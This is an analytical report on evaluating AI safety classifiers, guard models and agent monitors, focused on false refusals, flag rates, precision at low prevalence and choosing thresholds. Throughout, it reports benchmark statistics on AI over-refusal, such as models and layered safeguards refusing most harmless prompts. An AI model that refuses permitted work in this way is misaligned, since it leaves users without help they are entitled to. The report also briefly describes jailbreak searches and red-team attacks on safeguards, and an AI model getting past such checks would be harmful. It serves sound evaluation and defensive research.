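The simplest safe items are ordinary tasks. Alotaibi and Ahmed set the thresholds of four safeguards so that each blocked 1% of 805 general instructions. A product that often blocked such requests would be unusable. But few of them resemble anything harmful, so a low block rate is easy to achieve and is weak evidence of how a classifier handles sensitive subjects.

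Hard negatives are safe items that researchers choose because they resemble unsafe ones. XSTest has 250 safe prompts of this kind in ten categories, and OR-Bench has 80,000 automatically generated prompts that look toxic but are benign. Hard negatives reveal mistakes that ordinary tasks would miss. Because they are chosen for their difficulty, they produce a much higher over-refusal rate than most users would experience.

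XSTest's 200 unsafe prompts keep a model from doing well by answering everything, but they are a fairly easy test of whether it recognises harm. Hu asked six general-purpose language models to label 100 of the unsafe prompts and 100 safe ones. Five of the six identified every unsafe prompt, but their false positive rates ranged from 21% to 97%.

López-Ávila and colleagues show why a study needs both harmful and safe prompts. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open model, on refusals of requests for political propaganda and manipulation. Its average rate of unsafe responses on three general harm benchmarks fell from 26.26% to 0.14%, but its refusal rate on XSTest's safe prompts rose from 2% (5 prompts) to 74% (185 prompts).

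They also built pairs of prompts on the same political topic, one that the model should refuse and one that it should answer. Training on similar pairs cut refusals of the harmless prompts from 32.94% to 4.16%, while refusals of the harmful ones fell from 91.88% to 87.72%. Youden's J, the difference between the two refusal rates, rose from 0.59 to 0.84. Pairs like these make it harder for a model to succeed by reacting to the topic alone, and they show whether a model that refuses fewer harmless prompts also refuses fewer harmful ones.

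Real traffic, meaning whatever users actually send, has a realistic mix of requests for the product it came from, but it has no labels. Researchers must either label a sample or report only how often the classifier flags something. WildChat's creators did the labelling for the real conversations from which *TRACE* took its safe prompts.

### The same safeguard on different harmless prompts

Alotaibi and Ahmed ran each safeguard on two sets of harmless prompts. One had 100 prompts written as counterparts to the harmful requests in JailbreakBench, a test suite for attacks on language models. The other had 400 prompts sampled from OR-Bench. They tested the safeguards with Vicuna-7B, an open model from 2023.

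| Safeguard | Refused, matched benign prompts | Refused, OR-Bench sample |
|---|---|---|
| None (the model alone) | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Voting over altered copies of the prompt | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| Probe of the model's middle layer | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Guard model | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| System prompt that encourages refusal | 0.39 | 0.86 |

The same system prompt has a false refusal rate of 0.39 on matched prompts (95% interval 0.30 to 0.49) and 0.86 on OR-Bench (0.82 to 0.89), so chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference. Someone who compared its 0.39 on matched prompts with a competitor's 0.50 on OR-Bench would wrongly choose the system prompt, which has the higher rate on OR-Bench.

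No simple correction converts one set's rates into the other's. The system prompt's rate more than doubles on OR-Bench, while the rate for the probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, barely changes. The guard model's rate rises from 26% to 35%, but most of that increase comes from Vicuna, which refuses 8% of the first set and 16% of OR-Bench without any safeguard. The guard adds 18 percentage points on the first set and 19 on OR-Bench.

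Alotaibi and Ahmed had set the probe's threshold to block 1% of their general instructions. At that threshold, it added 18 percentage points to the refusal rate on the matched prompts. A developer could therefore truthfully report a 1% false positive rate even if the probe blocked nearly a fifth of users' harmless questions about sensitive subjects.

### How false refusals add up across layers

Many systems use several safeguards and let any one of them block a request. A harmless request then gets an answer only if every layer lets it through. If the layers make mistakes independently, with false refusal rates r₁, r₂ and so on, the combined rate is

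1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)(1 − r₃)…

Two independent layers that each refuse 10% of harmless requests would together refuse 19%. If both refused the same requests, the total would stay at 10%, and if they refused none in common, it would be 20%.

If the seven safeguards refused prompts independently of one another, at least one of them would be expected to refuse 81% of the matched prompts. When each safeguard was tested separately, the actual share was 60%, because their refusals overlapped. Some of this overlap occurs because every safeguard's rate includes refusals by Vicuna itself. If Vicuna refuses the same eight prompts each time and the remaining refusals are independent, the expected share falls to about 68%. The safeguards' own mistakes therefore overlap less than the gap between 81% and 60% suggests.

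When Alotaibi and Ahmed assembled all seven layers, the full system refused 83 of the 100 prompts, a result neither calculation had predicted. The 83 included 23 that no safeguard had refused alone. The system prompt adds an instruction to what Vicuna reads, and the voting method replaces the request with altered copies. Combined with the other layers, these two caused refusals that neither caused alone. On the OR-Bench sample, the full system refused 398 of 400 harmless prompts.

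These refusals added almost no protection against the main attack in the study, an automated search for wording that gets past the safeguards. The guard model alone cut the attack's success rate from 0.74 to 0.03. Using all seven layers cut it to 0.02, but the experiment could not distinguish that difference from zero, and false refusals rose from 0.26 to 0.83. Most of the study used one old, weakly protected model, so these rates may not apply to a commercial product. But the gap between the calculated over-refusal rate of 0.60 and the measured rate of 0.83 is a good reason to test the assembled system instead of calculating its rate from its parts.

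Layers can also work as a cascade, in which a later classifier has to confirm what an earlier one flags. Cunningham and colleagues describe a version in which a classifier that uses little compute screens all traffic and sends about 10% of it to a more accurate one. A flag from the first stage alone doesn't cause a refusal, so the system's false positive rate can't exceed the second stage's own rate. But misses add up across the stages, because a harmful exchange that the first stage lets through never reaches the second. The researchers therefore set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of their example attacks.

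### When a low refusal rate means missing safeguards

A model that never refuses gets a perfect over-refusal score. Weidener and colleagues designed *RefusalBench* to distinguish such models from those with good judgement, and ran it on 19 models in May 2026.

The main test has 47 sets of three prompts about designing or analysing proteins. Each set repeats one task with three different proteins. For example, one set asks for a protein that binds tightly to a target. In the benign version the target is a human receptor, in the borderline version it comes from the tuberculosis bacterium, and in the dual-use version it is a toxin made by *Staphylococcus aureus*. Dual-use material has both legitimate and harmful applications. Each model received every prompt five times, and a panel of other language models classified the replies.

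A separate set of 15 control prompts tests whether a model refuses clearly harmful requests. Each prompt asks for practical help in optimising something harmful and mentions no defensive or medical purpose. The researchers expected a well-aligned model to refuse at least 95% of the time, and grouped the models into tiers by refusal rate. The eight models in tier A reached 95%, the seven in tier B refused between 9% and 73% of the time, and the three in tier C refused 1.3% of the time. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super, at 89.3%, fell between tiers A and B.

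| Model | Benign prompts refused | Dual-use prompts refused | Controls refused | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4% | 0.9% | 1.3% | C |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 100.0% | A |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 17.0% | 96.0% | A |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 4.3% | 42.1% | 10.7% | B |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% | A |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100.0% | 100.0% | A |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 100.0% | A |

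The first four models refuse benign prompts at similarly low rates. Of these, Mistral Large 3 answers nearly all the controls and Grok 4.20 refuses all of them, so a low refusal rate on benign prompts doesn't show how a model handles the controls. A high refusal rate on dual-use prompts doesn't show that a model can tell them from benign ones. Kimi K2.6 refuses nearly all the dual-use prompts but also 91.5% of the benign ones, so its Youden's J is only 0.04. From Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.7, refusals of benign prompts more than doubled while refusals of dual-use prompts could not rise any further, so J fell from 0.67 to 0.23.

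These J values count every refusal of a dual-use prompt as correct, which is debatable. The dual-use prompts keep a legitimate research context. For example, a protein that binds a toxin could lead to a treatment. If the controls are the positive class instead, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's J rises from 0.13 to 0.92. Weidener and colleagues publish both versions, and readers who think a model should help with most dual-use research will prefer the second.

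The controls have weaknesses too. There are only 15, and asking each one five times does not make them 75 different tests. A program classified the replies by searching for refusal phrases. When checked against the panel of language models, it disagreed on four replies, all of them hedged refusals that it had missed. GPT-5.4 Mini often refuses indirectly, which may partly explain why it appears to refuse more dual-use prompts than controls. For the Anthropic models, every refusal of a control came from a filter outside the model, so their results describe the service that customers use rather than the model alone. These problems affect the finer rankings much more than the contrast between 1.3% and 100%.

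### Which way guard models err

In *Safety-Flag*, Hu combined about 200 items from each of seven existing benchmarks, with roughly equal numbers of harmful and benign items. Hu instructed the six general-purpose models to decide whether content should be flagged, and their errors differed widely. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the benign items and missed 8% of the harmful ones, while OLMo-2-7B flagged 10% of the benign items and missed 54% of the harmful ones.

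Hu also tested four dedicated guard models on six of the benchmarks, leaving out one about everyday morality. All four raised fewer false alarms than the general-purpose models, whose false-alarm rate averaged 32.9%, but two missed a large share of the harmful items. Three of the four also appear in *TRACE*.

| Guard model | Benign items flagged, *Safety-Flag* | Harmful items missed, *Safety-Flag* | Higher error rate on *TRACE* |
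|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 9B | 3.8% | 50.2% | false positives |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4.8% | 34.5% | misses |
| WildGuard 7B | 13.1% | 10.9% | misses |
| Aegis 7B | 18.7% | 16.7% | not tested |

Both benchmarks show that Llama Guard 3 mostly misses harm, but their results for ShieldGemma conflict. It rarely flags benign items in *Safety-Flag* but flags far too many in *TRACE*. Hu attributes ShieldGemma's misses to its policy, which covers only four types of harm, so it passes much of what a broader benchmark labels harmful. That doesn't explain the false positives on *TRACE*, whose safe prompts come from real conversations and should be easier to recognize as safe than XSTest's hard negatives.

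The difference may come from how the researchers queried ShieldGemma. *Safety-Flag* tests how much wording matters for general-purpose models. With the original instruction, Llama-3.1-8B flagged 97% of XSTest's safe prompts. The rate fell to 33% when Hu swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag", and to 49% when Hu reworded the instruction. A false positive rate therefore depends on a model's instructions and threshold, so calling a guard "over-cautious" without stating them can mislead.

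The rate of wrong flags also depends on which benign items are tested. Gemma-2-9B, another general-purpose model, wrongly flagged 34% of the safe items from XSTest but only 7% of those from ToxiChat, a set of Reddit dialogues. (ToxiChat is not ToxicChat, the set of chatbot prompts in the Artificial Analysis comparison.) Averaging over benchmarks hides this variation, and a developer whose users' messages resemble neither set can't tell which rate to expect.

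### What a production flag rate measures

Developers can measure how often a classifier flags real traffic without labelling anything. Those flags include correct ones, so

flag rate = π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × false positive rate,

where π is the share of traffic that is unsafe. The same formula gave the share of outputs that a judge reports as unsafe. When one item in a thousand is unsafe, a classifier with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.10 flags 10.07% of items, which is almost exactly its false positive rate.

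The flag rate approximates the false positive rate only when correct flags are a small part of all flags, so if a classifier flags very little traffic, harmful traffic has to be even rarer. Cunningham and colleagues report a flag rate of 0.05%. Suppose that the classifier catches 80% of harmful traffic. If one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, correct flags make up 0.008% of traffic, and the false positive rate is about 0.042%. If one in 2,000 is harmful, the false positive rate is only about 0.010%, a fifth of the flag rate. A developer can check what share of flags are correct by reading a sample of them.

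The flag rate still puts an upper limit on the false positive rate. False positives can't outnumber flags, so the false positive rate is at most the flag rate divided by 1 − π, the share of traffic that is harmless. If nearly all traffic is harmless, a flag rate of 0.05% means the classifier wrongly flags at most about 500 in every million harmless exchanges. Because this limit comes from real use, it is better evidence about the burden on ordinary users than any XSTest result, but it may hide a much higher rate among the few users who work in biology or chemistry.

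A low flag rate is not evidence that a classifier catches harm, because a switched-off classifier flags nothing. The flag rate of Anthropic's system fell from 0.38% of production traffic in the earlier version to 0.05%, which could reflect fewer false positives, more misses, or a change in what users were asking.

Cunningham and colleagues therefore also tested how well their classifiers resist attack. In one comparison, they set two designs to flag 0.1% of WildChat conversations, then had people try to extract answers to eight dangerous questions. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it produced sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the questions. The older design had 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts. The newer one, which reads each answer together with the question, had 2 in 226,000, about half as many per attempt. Because both designs flagged the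 same share of WildChat, the improvement can't be explained by flagging more ordinary conversations. However, two vulnerabilities are too few to estimate its size precisely.

The researchers report that in more than 1,700 hours of attacks on the final system, no attack obtained answers to all eight questions that were as detailed as an unprotected model's. This is good evidence that the system resists determined attackers, but it doesn't measure sensitivity, which is the share of a known set of harmful exchanges that the classifier flags.

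### Claude Fable 5

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it wrote that the model's safeguards triggered on average in less than 5% of sessions. This is a flag rate, which includes correct triggers, so the share of sessions with a false positive must be lower.

A session can contain many requests, so this figure isn't comparable with a rate per request. If every session had ten requests and each had the same independent chance of a flag, a session rate of 5% would correspond to about 0.5% of requests. In practice, flags probably cluster, because the text that caused one block stays in the conversation and can cause another. That would make the rate per request higher. Counting flagged requests may also understate the effect on users, because after a switch the weaker model answers the rest of the conversation unless the user intervenes.

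The share of users affected could also be very different. Suppose each user has 20 sessions a month and the classifiers trigger in 5% of all sessions. If the triggers are spread evenly, every user has one affected session a month. If they all fall on the same people, 5% of users are affected in every session and no one else is affected. A biology teacher could be in that 5%, and an average over sessions would not show that the product was nearly useless for the teacher's work.

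Anthropic also estimated that restrictions on using Fable 5 to develop advanced AI would affect about 0.03% of traffic (Fortune, 2026). That figure covers one category of request, while the 5% figure is an average for the launch safeguards measured by session, so their ratio has no clear meaning. Anthropic later told Fortune that it would make those restrictions visible to users. Users can't report a mistaken restriction they can't see, so it won't be included in counts based on complaints.

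The launch figure also describes a system that has since changed. When Anthropic redeployed Fable 5 with a new classifier, it said that harmless coding and debugging requests would trigger the classifier more often. But it has relaxed the biology safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked because it judged that misuse could be catastrophic and that waiting for a better classifier would delay the release by weeks or months. In August it rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, which reduced biology-related fallbacks across its products by about 85% in its tests.

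The reduction applies to all biology fallbacks, including justified ones, and the announcement doesn't give the rate before or after the change. Fable 5 still passes requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5 after the change. Anthropic regards this as correct because those subjects are dual-use, but someone developing a drug would consider it over-refusal.

Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content, but the announcement gives no miss rate for either version. An 85% cut leaves 15 of every 100 earlier fallbacks. On the same traffic, the new classifier can therefore still catch everything the old one rightly caught only if Anthropic wanted to block at most 15 of those 100 requests. If it wanted to block 30, at least 15 now get through. A share below 15% is plausible for a classifier that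 blocked almost all biology, including questions about lab results and schoolwork. Anthropic could show whether the new version misses more by running both versions on the same set of harmful and dual-use requests and publishing the share that each one misses.

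## Choosing a threshold when harm is rare and misses are costly

To choose a good threshold, a developer needs to know the classifier's error rates at each one, how rare harm is in the product's traffic, and how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Most test sets are a poor guide to the last two, because they contain far more harm than real traffic and don't measure the consequences of errors.

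### Precision and prevalence

If a share π of all items is unsafe, a classifier with sensitivity S and false positive rate F correctly flags a share πS of all items and wrongly flags a share (1 − π)F. Precision follows from these two shares:

precision = πS / (πS + (1 − π)F).

At a prevalence of 0.1%, one million requests include 1,000 unsafe ones and 999,000 safe ones. The table compares two classifiers that both have a sensitivity of 95%.

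| | Specificity 99% | Specificity 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests caught | 950 | 950 |
| Unsafe requests missed | 50 | 50 |
| Safe requests flagged | 9,990 | 999 |
| Precision | 8.7% | 48.7% |

The first classifier raises more than ten false alarms for every correct one. Even if it caught all 1,000 unsafe requests, its precision would rise only to 9.1%.

On a balanced test set, where half of the items are unsafe, the two would have precision of 99.0% and 99.9%, and F1 scores of 0.969 and 0.974. Most readers would call them equally good, although one produces ten times as many false alarms.

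Dividing the correct flags by the wrong ones separates the effect of the traffic from that of the classifier:

correct flags / wrong flags = π / (1 − π) × S / F.

Prevalence affects only the first factor, which is the same for every classifier, so the classifier with the highest ratio S/F has the highest precision. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for tools that detect made-up citations, found that the ranking of tools by precision stayed essentially the same as the prevalence of made-up citations varied from 1% to 5%. Even the best independent tool reached a precision of only about 16% at a prevalence of 2%.

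For half of a classifier's flags to be correct, S/F must equal the number of safe items per unsafe item. At a prevalence of 0.1%, that number is 999, while the two classifiers in the table have ratios of 95 and 950. A high ratio is not enough, though, because a detector that flags only the most blatant one in a thousand unsafe items, and never flags a safe one, has an infinite ratio but misses nearly all the unsafe items.

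Estimates of real prevalence vary widely with the product and the type of harm. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and 0.01% contain possible signs of psychosis or mania. Even the better classifier in the table would have a precision of only 32% on the first group and 8.7% on the second. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether monitors can predict that an agent's actions will lead to something unethical, assumes a prevalence of 8%. This is roughly the share of malicious queries in real chatbot traffic, which the paper describes as only a proxy for how often models misbehave.

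*StepShield* (2026), a benchmark for detecting rogue agents, calculates precision at its test set's rogue rate of 8.1%, which it calls realistic. Its best detector, a language model acting as a judge, caught 95.4% of rogue runs and flagged 5.6% of safe ones, for a precision of about 60%. Another detector, StaticGuard, caught 86% of rogue runs but flagged 78% of safe ones. Its precision was 8.9%, barely above the 8.1% expected from picking runs at random. If only one run in a thousand went rogue, the judge's precision would be 1.7%.

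*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (Ho, Khushu and Raza, 2026) recommends reporting precision over a plausible range of prevalences, since developers rarely know the true one. In its hypothetical example, a defence against deepfake fraud stops 90% of attacks and lets 99% of legitimate calls through. Its precision is 47.6% if 1% of calls are attacks, 8.3% at 0.1%, and 0.9% at 0.01%. The paper also suggests using the defence only at high-stakes moments, such as large transfers, where attacks should make up a larger share of the cases it checks.

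### What a high AUROC leaves out

Researchers often summarise a detector by the area under its receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which doesn't depend on prevalence or on any one threshold. The curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate at every threshold. The area under it, the AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe item scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one. It is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for a perfect ranking.

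AUROC has two advantages over F1. A rule that gives every item the same score gets an AUROC of 0.5 on any test set, and researchers can compare detectors before choosing a threshold. But AUROC measures only how well a detector ranks items, and it gives weight to thresholds that nobody would use, such as those that flag 40% of safe items.

Abbasi and colleagues measured how much this matters for detectors of hijacked agents. They first audited eleven evaluations of such detectors, in which attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. None varied that share, and only four reported a measure that covers more than one threshold.

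The researchers then trained detectors on AgentDrift, a set of 12,536 synthetic agent records. One was a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, that used counts of each tool and features such as record length. They chose the threshold that caught 80% of the attacks in the training data and tested the detector on 831 hijacked sessions and 825 safe ones. Its AUROC was 0.879. It caught 77.1% of the hijacked sessions and flagged 19.2% of the safe ones. The table applies those two rates to 1,000 sessions at different attack rates.

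| Share of sessions hijacked | Hijacks caught | False alarms | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 386 | 96 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| 10% | 77 | 173 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| 2% | 15 | 188 | 0.076 | 0.14 |
| 0.1% | 0.8 | 192 | 0.004 | 0.01 |

The AUROC is 0.879 in every row, but an analyst would read about 12 false alarms for each real hijack at a 2% attack rate and about 250 at 0.1%.

Precision also depended on the mix of safe sessions. The detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary benign sessions but 38.7% of hard negatives, which are safe sessions that resemble attacks. With the same detector, threshold and 2% attack rate, precision was 0.117 if all the safe sessions were ordinary and 0.039 if all were hard negatives. The figure of 0.076 comes from a test set in which 27% of the safe sessions were hard negatives.

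The same thing happened with AlignmentCheck, a published monitor that asks a language model whether an agent's latest action serves a goal the user didn't set. Abbasi and colleagues ran it with Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AgentDrift and on recorded runs from AgentDojo. It caught 87% of hijacks on AgentDrift and 88% on AgentDojo, so recall alone would show almost no difference. But it flagged 31.3% of the safe sessions on AgentDrift and only 3.8% on AgentDojo. If 2% of sessions were attacks, its precision would be 0.054 on AgentDrift and 0.320 on AgentDojo.

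To predict a classifier's precision in a product, a developer needs its false positive rate on safe items like those the product will receive. The best reports give a separate rate for each kind of safe item, including hard negatives.

### Precision-recall curves and recall at a low false positive rate

A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall as the threshold moves. The area under this curve (AUPRC) falls as harm becomes rarer, because precision falls. Random scores give an AUPRC about equal to the prevalence, so 0.23 would be below chance on a balanced test set but well above chance where 2% of items are unsafe.

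Researchers can recalculate a precision-recall curve for a prevalence other than the test set's own. Areas under the curve (AUPRC) from different test sets are comparable only after they are adjusted to a common prevalence. Abbasi and colleagues recalculated the logistic regression's AUPRC, which was 0.523 at a 10% attack rate, 0.232 at 2% and 0.156 at 1%. They also tested a neural network that takes the sequence of tool calls as input. Its AUROC was modestly higher than the logistic regression's (0.936 against 0.879), and its AUPRC at a 2% attack rate was well above the logistic regression's (0.382 against 0.232).

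Plotting a curve requires a score whose threshold can be varied, but many guard models output only a label. *TWGuard* (2026), a case study of guards for local linguistic contexts, therefore estimates a probability for the positive class and varies the threshold on that. The paper also reports the false positive rate because, in its developers' deployment experience, false positives made the product considerably worse to use and raised maintenance costs.

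A third measure is recall at a fixed false positive rate. The researcher picks the highest rate acceptable for the product, say 1%, sets the threshold so that the classifier stays within it, and reports the recall at that threshold. This is usually the most useful figure for someone installing a guard, because it gives the share of harm the guard catches while keeping false alarms within the chosen limit.

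In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) show how far recall can fall below its value at the default threshold when false positives are kept low. They trained Llama-3-8B, an open model, to classify text as safe or unsafe, and tested it with and without written reasoning before the label. They calculated its score from the probabilities it gave to the words "Safe" and "Unsafe". With reasoning, its average recall over nine test sets was 76.9% at the default threshold, where it flagged 15.3% of safe items. With false positives held to 1%, recall dropped to 13.8%. Without reasoning, recall at the same 1% limit was 40.0%, even though that version had lower accuracy overall.

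The next table applies these averages to a million requests at a prevalence of 0.1%.

| Version and threshold | Unsafe requests caught | Safe requests flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| With reasoning, default threshold | 769 | 152,847 | 0.5% |
| With reasoning, 1% false positives | 138 | 9,990 | 1.4% |
| Without reasoning, 1% false positives | 400 | 9,990 | 3.8% |

Chegini and colleagues traced the drop to overconfidence. In one example, a model's estimated probability that a safe input was unsafe rose from 9% to 99% as it reasoned. When some safe inputs score 99%, a threshold high enough to exclude them also excludes most of the unsafe inputs. The researchers also tested detectors of false statements. For one detector, reasoning improved AUROC but lowered recall at the strictest false positive rates, so which of two classifiers is better can depend on the measure used. Reasoning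 did help on one test set where it caused few false positives. The models tested date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

The usual 1% limit on the false positive rate is a convention, and it can be far too loose. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a classifier with a 1% false positive rate has a precision of at most 9.1%, even if it catches every harmful case. A developer can instead set the limit from the number of false alarms that users or analysts would accept.

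### Thresholds that stop working

A threshold set for 1% false positives may give a different rate after the underlying model is updated. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, studied probes of language models' internal activations. They set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts, replaced the model with an updated version, and ran the same prompts again. The false positive rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons and fell by at least half in one.

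In the worst case the false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, yet AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of the 18. An update that raises every score by the same amount leaves the ranking, and therefore AUROC, unchanged but pushes many safe items over the threshold. A team that monitored only AUROC would have missed the 15-fold increase in harmless prompts blocked by the guard. Resetting the threshold on known benign prompts brought the false positive rate back to its target in all nine comparisons in the first phase of the study.

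New material can change the false positive rate, just as a new model can. When Abbasi and colleagues hid all the tool names from their logistic regression, to simulate a test in which every tool was new to it, the share of safe sessions it flagged rose from 19.2% to 65.7% at the same threshold. Developers therefore need to measure the false positive rate again whenever the model, the tools or the users change.

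### How many safe items a test needs

Low false positive rates are hard to establish with small test sets. If a classifier's true false positive rate is F, the chance that it flags none of n independent safe items is (1 − F)ⁿ. After a test with no false alarms, the 95% upper bound on F is the rate at which this chance equals 5%, which is about 3/n.

The table shows what we can conclude from such a clean result. The last column gives the lowest precision consistent with the bound, assuming 95% sensitivity and 0.1% prevalence.

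| Safe items tested, none flagged | Upper bound on false positive rate | Lowest precision |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 7% |
| 825 | 0.36% | 21% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 49% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 90% |

Even a perfect result on XSTest's 250 safe prompts doesn't show that the false positive rate is below about 1.2%. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of such prompts would still flag none of the 250 about 8% of the time. A single false positive raises the bound to about 4.7/n, or 1.9% for 250 prompts. Small sets also make recall at 1% false positives unreliable, because 1% of 250 is two or three prompts, so the threshold depends on the few safe prompts that happen to score highest.

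Abbasi and colleagues tested a classifier based on the words in each record. It flagged none of the 825 safe test sessions, which gives a precision of 1.000, but they report that its false positive rate could be as high as 0.4% and its precision at a 2% attack rate as low as 0.771. *PreAct-Bench* also reports a precision of 1.000 for GPT-5.4, at a prevalence of 8%. Even if that result covers all 500 of the benchmark's ethical records, the false positive rate could be as high as 0.6% and precision as low as 0.91.

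The same arithmetic applies to misses. A model that refuses all 15 of RefusalBench's control prompts could still answer up to 18% of similar prompts.

These bounds cover only the random error from sampling one population of items. Abbasi and colleagues' word-based classifier had learned the templates that generated the AgentDrift records, and its AUROC on AgentDojo was 0.520, about the same as guessing. Testing it on thousands more safe sessions from AgentDrift would have tightened the bound without revealing this problem.

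### The case for ranking by recall

Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) argue that recall should come first when a classifier guards against harm, because missing harmful content "poses greater risk than incorrectly flagging safe content". In *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, they compared 14 guards on 79,331 items and ranked them by recall. They are most critical of guards that seldom flag anything, such as GPT-OSS Safeguard, which missed 75% of the unsafe items. They call its 25% recall rate "insufficient regardless of precision".

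A guard that lets through three in four harmful requests offers little protection, and F1 or accuracy can obscure that. A false alarm may only make a user spend a minute rephrasing, whereas a miss can do permanent damage and can hurt someone who never used the product. OpenAI makes a related point about detecting conversations with users in distress: "To get useful recall, we have to tolerate some false positives."

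The benchmark combines four public datasets and has 43,393 unsafe items (54.7%) and 35,938 safe ones. The unsafe items come from all four datasets, but every safe item comes from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text with automated toxicity scores. Harsh and colleagues labelled a text from that collection unsafe if its highest score was above 0.5. They name the single source of safe items as a limitation.

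The paper prints a confusion matrix for every guard. In the matrix for Qwen Guard, which had the highest recall, 46.0% of all items are true positives, 8.8% are false negatives, 20.9% are false positives and 24.4% are true negatives. Qwen Guard therefore catches 84% of the unsafe items but passes only 54% of the safe ones. For the other 13 guards, the matrices conflict with the precision figures in the paper's tables. The specificities below come from the tables, where the "ROC-AUC" column is the average of recall and specificity.

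| Guard | Rank by recall | Recall | Specificity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Guard | 1 | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.756 |
| Nemotron Safety | 2 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.761 |
| Granite Guardian | 5 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.726 |
| PoliteGuard | 9 | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.578 |
| ShieldGemma | 11 | 0.45 | 0.88 | 0.586 |
| GPT-OSS Safeguard | 13 | 0.25 | 0.93 | 0.380 |
| Always "unsafe" | – | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.707 |

A rule that labels everything unsafe would top this ranking with perfect recall. It would also have an F1 of 0.707 by the formula for the constant baseline, higher than eight of the 14 guards. Nobody would deploy it, so anyone who ranks by recall must be assuming some minimum specificity, but the ranking doesn't include one.

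The problem also affects the real guards. PoliteGuard, built to detect impolite text, flags 59% of the unsafe items and 54% of the safe ones, so its labels are nearly worthless here. It still ranks two places above ShieldGemma, which flags 45% of the unsafe items and only 12% of the safe ones. The Matthews correlation coefficient, which Harsh and colleagues report in an appendix, reverses that order, at 0.05 for PoliteGuard and 0.36 for ShieldGemma.

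Qwen Guard's 54% probably understates how well it would handle ordinary requests. More than half of the safe items (19,519) had toxicity scores between 0.4 and 0.5, just below the cutoff, and Harsh and colleagues counted the guard's "controversial" label as unsafe. These choices affect the absolute rates, but they don't justify a ranking in which a guard that labeled everything "unsafe" would come first.

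The word "conservative" is used in opposite senses. Harsh and colleagues use it for guards that rarely flag anything, while Anthropic calls Claude Fable 5's safeguards "deliberately conservative" because they flag a good deal of harmless work. A buyer who reads the word can't tell which error a guard tends to make without seeing both error rates.

### Putting a price on each error

The claim that misses are worse than false alarms can go straight into the calculation. If a miss costs c₁ and a false alarm costs c₂, the expected cost per item is

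π(1 − S)c₁ + (1 − π)F c₂.

Only the ratio r = c₁/c₂ matters for choosing between classifiers. The table uses classifiers A, B and C again, which all have an F1 of 0.593 on the same 1,000 items. They have 36, 20 and 4 misses and 52, 90 and 128 false alarms, respectively. Total costs are given as multiples of the cost of one false alarm.

| Cost of a miss (r) | A | B | C | Flag nothing | Flag everything |
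|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88 | 110 | 132 | 100 | 900 |
| 2.375 | 137.5 | 137.5 | 137.5 | 237.5 | 900 |
| 10 | 412 | 290 | 168 | 1,000 | 900 |
| 200 | 7,252 | 4,090 | 928 | 20,000 | 900 |

A is the best of the three if a miss is less than 2.375 times as bad as a false alarm, and C is the best if it is more. At exactly 2.375 they are equally good, because at an F1 of 0.593 one fewer miss offsets 2.375 more false alarms. Someone who thinks a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm has a clear reason to choose C, and F1 would not have shown it.

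The break-even ratio depends on how rare harm is. For two classifiers where the one with higher sensitivity also has the higher false positive rate, it is

r = (1 − π)/π × (difference in F) / (difference in S).

If prevalence fell from 10% to 0.1% and the error rates stayed the same, the break-even ratio between A and C would rise from 2.375 to about 264. At that prevalence, A would still be the better choice even if a miss were 100 times as bad as a false alarm, so choosing between them requires an estimate of how much worse a miss is.

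The same formula applies to Qwen Guard and Nemotron Safety, the two leaders on the 14-guard benchmark. On the benchmark's own items, Qwen Guard raises about 1.8 extra false alarms for each unsafe item it catches beyond Nemotron Safety's total. At a prevalence of 0.1%, the same error rates would give about 2,200 extra false alarms per extra catch. The real number may well be lower, because so many of the benchmark's safe items are borderline. But a company that picks Qwen Guard for its higher recall is still accepting extra false alarms, and a ranking by recall doesn't show how many.

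With a single classifier, the developer can use r to set the threshold. If the score p reliably estimates the probability that an item is unsafe, passing the item has an expected loss of p × c₁ and flagging it has an expected loss of (1 − p) × c₂. Flagging has the lower expected loss when p is above 1/(1 + r), so the more harmful misses are relative to false alarms, the lower the threshold should be. It is 0.5 if the two errors are equally harmful, 0.1 if a miss is nine times as harmful, and 0.01 if it is 99 times as harmful.

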